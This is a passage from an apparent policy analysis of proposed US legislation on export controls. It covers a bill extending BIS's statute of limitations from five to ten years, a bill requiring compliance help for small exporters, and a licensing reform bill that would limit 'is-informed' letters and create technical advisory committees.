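BIS normally has five years from a violation to start a civil case. The House bill *H.R. 8202* (2026) would give it ten, and would give prosecutors ten years to obtain an indictment. BIS would have to issue a charging letter by the deadline but could finish the case later.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Senators Husted (Republican) and Warner (Democrat) proposed the same wording in the U.S. Senate's *Ten-Year Statute of Limitations for Export Control Violations* (2026). Their bill went to the Senate Banking Committee on 7 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

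Assistant Secretary David Peters had asked Congress for the change on 24 February, Torres Trade Law reported. The Applied case, which BIS had announced earlier that month, shows why it appeals to investigators. Applied's first unlawful shipments left Korea in March 2021. Unless the company had agreed to more time, the five-year limit would have begun to bar penalties for them only weeks after the settlement.

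Companies can already waive the time limit, and many do when they want to negotiate. Cadence's 2025 settlement covered sales dating back to 2015. The bill would therefore matter most when a company refuses to cooperate, or when nobody discovers the violation for years.

A longer statute of limitations would also raise the chance of punishment. If a hidden violation has a 5 percent chance of coming to light each year, BIS has about a 23 percent chance of learning of it within five years and about a 40 percent chance within ten. At that rate, the extension would increase the expected fine by about three-quarters, nearly as much as doubling the maximum would. The gain would be smaller in practice, because companies care less about fines that are many years away and BIS needs some of the time to investigate.

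The extra years would also give employees more time to report export control violations. The Senate has passed a separate bill, *S. 1473*, which would set up a programme of incentives and protections for people who do so.

#### The sanctions precedent

Congress made the same change for most economic sanctions in April 2024, when it doubled the time limit for bringing civil and criminal cases from five years to ten. The extension took effect as soon as the president signed it, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Not So Fast*. Congress did not say whether the extension covered earlier violations, but the law firm did not expect it to revive expired claims, because the Supreme Court has ruled against retroactive criminal laws.

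H.R. 8202 does not mention earlier violations either. If courts treated it the same way, BIS still could not pursue a sale that was already more than five years old when the bill became law, but it would probably gain five more years to pursue a newer one. For a sale in June 2022, the deadline would move from June 2027 to June 2032.

The time limit bill could therefore affect companies sooner than the penalty bill, which covers only future violations. The United States greatly expanded its controls on trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the first violations of those rules will pass the five-year limit in early 2027.

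Consistency is a good argument for the extension. When a sale breaks both sanctions and export controls, as some of Haas's did, the Treasury can pursue it for ten years, while BIS has to act within five.

Exporters have reasons to object, however. BIS requires them to keep records for only five years, and H.R. 8202 does not change that. A company could be charged over an eight-year-old sale after lawfully discarding the emails that might have explained it, and the employees involved may have left. Companies would probably keep records for ten years instead, which would be harder for a firm with nine employees than for a large company like Bosch.

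A longer time limit could also slow BIS down. It would keep some cases in the backlog Kessler described from expiring, but without more agents, it might mainly let them wait longer.

### A duty to help exporters comply

The *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to what critics of the outreach slowdown want. It would require the president to send Congress a plan every two years for helping American exporters, especially small and medium-sized ones. The plan should cover counselling on licence applications, online and in-person training, and reviews of companies' compliance programmes.

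The bill would also require the Commerce Department to hold the Update Conference every year and open it to the public. Before issuing a major new rule, BIS would have to explain to industry and the public what the rule is for and how it will work.

That last requirement would have changed how BIS introduced the remote access rule, which took effect on the day it was published. Companies could have raised their questions about linked data centres before the 90-day deadline began. But early notice of a new control also gives buyers time to stockpile the goods. The bill does not define "major", so BIS could avoid the requirement by deciding that a rule was not major.

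The bill's reporting requirements are more precise. BIS would have to give Congress a detailed list of its efforts to help exporters, which its latest report covered in two sentences. It would also have to report how many requests it received for advisory opinions and product classification rulings, how many it answered, and how long the answers took. Congress could then see whether help for exporters was growing or shrinking.

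The bill would restore some guidance, but it would guarantee only the conference. The president would have to submit a plan for seminars and visits, but nobody would be required to carry it out. The bill provides no money or staff and sets no deadline for answering questions. ECRA already directs the Commerce Department to help exporters comply, and that duty did not prevent the slowdown.

A conference in Washington would probably not have reached a company like Coastal PVA. The result for such a company would depend on what BIS did with the plan.

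The committee approved the bill by 39 to 5, according to WTFVote's *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act*. Its sponsors wrote in the bill that keeping businesses informed is "critical" to national security and that training is especially valuable to companies without large compliance departments. The bill costs little and weakens no penalty, so it is compatible with the bills for tougher enforcement. Shreve, one of its sponsors, also leads a bill to let BIS hire engineers and AI researchers at competitive pay.

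### Licensing and advisory committees

The licensing bill addresses a different gap in guidance. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, as it did with Applied in September 2020. Other companies may not know about the requirement. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) lists uncertainty about these letters among the motives for the bill, along with growing licence delays. The article also mentions that the AI developer Anthropic had recently suspended access to two AI models after receiving such a letter.

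McCaul led the House bill, and Senator Cramer, a Republican, and Senator Kim introduced the Senate version, S. 4835, in June 2026. McCaul also proposed adding the measure to the defence bill that month, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), but it is not on the Cloakroom's list of amendments either.

Under McCaul's text, an is-informed letter would expire unless BIS published it or turned it into a regulation within 60 days of issuing a licence under it. Publication would help companies that sell similar products and make it harder for a rival to take over business that the recipient had to give up. But because the 60 days would start only when BIS issued a licence, it could apparently keep a letter private indefinitely by refusing every application.

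The bill would also give BIS 90 days after enactment to publish the standards its officers use to review licence applications that face a presumption of denial. Exporters have little idea what can overcome that presumption, so clear standards would help them decide whether an application was worth the wait. BIS may fear that applicants would also use the standards to tailor what they write.

*Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from the Office of Senator Kevin Cramer, identifies a new set of technical advisory committees as the most significant change. McCaul's version requires eight, on subjects from computing and biotechnology to regulations and procedures. Each would include specialists from industry, universities and national security, who would serve three-year terms and sign non-disclosure agreements.

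The bill would require each committee to meet at least every 120 days, or about 24 meetings a year across all the committees. BIS's advisory committees held 23 in fiscal 2023, so the bill would restore meetings to roughly their earlier frequency and make it harder for BIS to let them lapse.

The committees would mostly give the government advice from industry, and their members could not share what they learned in confidence. Large technology companies are more likely than small exporters to have specialists to spare for them. A small exporter would benefit only if the committee on regulations and procedures persuaded BIS to write clearer rules.

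The sponsors emphasise security more than help for exporters. In *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026), Kim describes the aim as keeping advanced technology "out of the hands of China and other adversaries". Bennet also reports that the bill would increase BIS's funding, but McCaul's text provides no money. It also sets no deadline for licence decisions, although delays were one of the reasons for proposing it.

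Only one member of the House committee voted against the bill, according to the copy of Cramer's announcement on Capitol Releases. Officials could reasonably object that "is-informed" letters are useful because they are quick and private. Foreign buyers can learn from a published letter which products worry Washington, and they may order more of those products from suppliers who do not yet need a licence.
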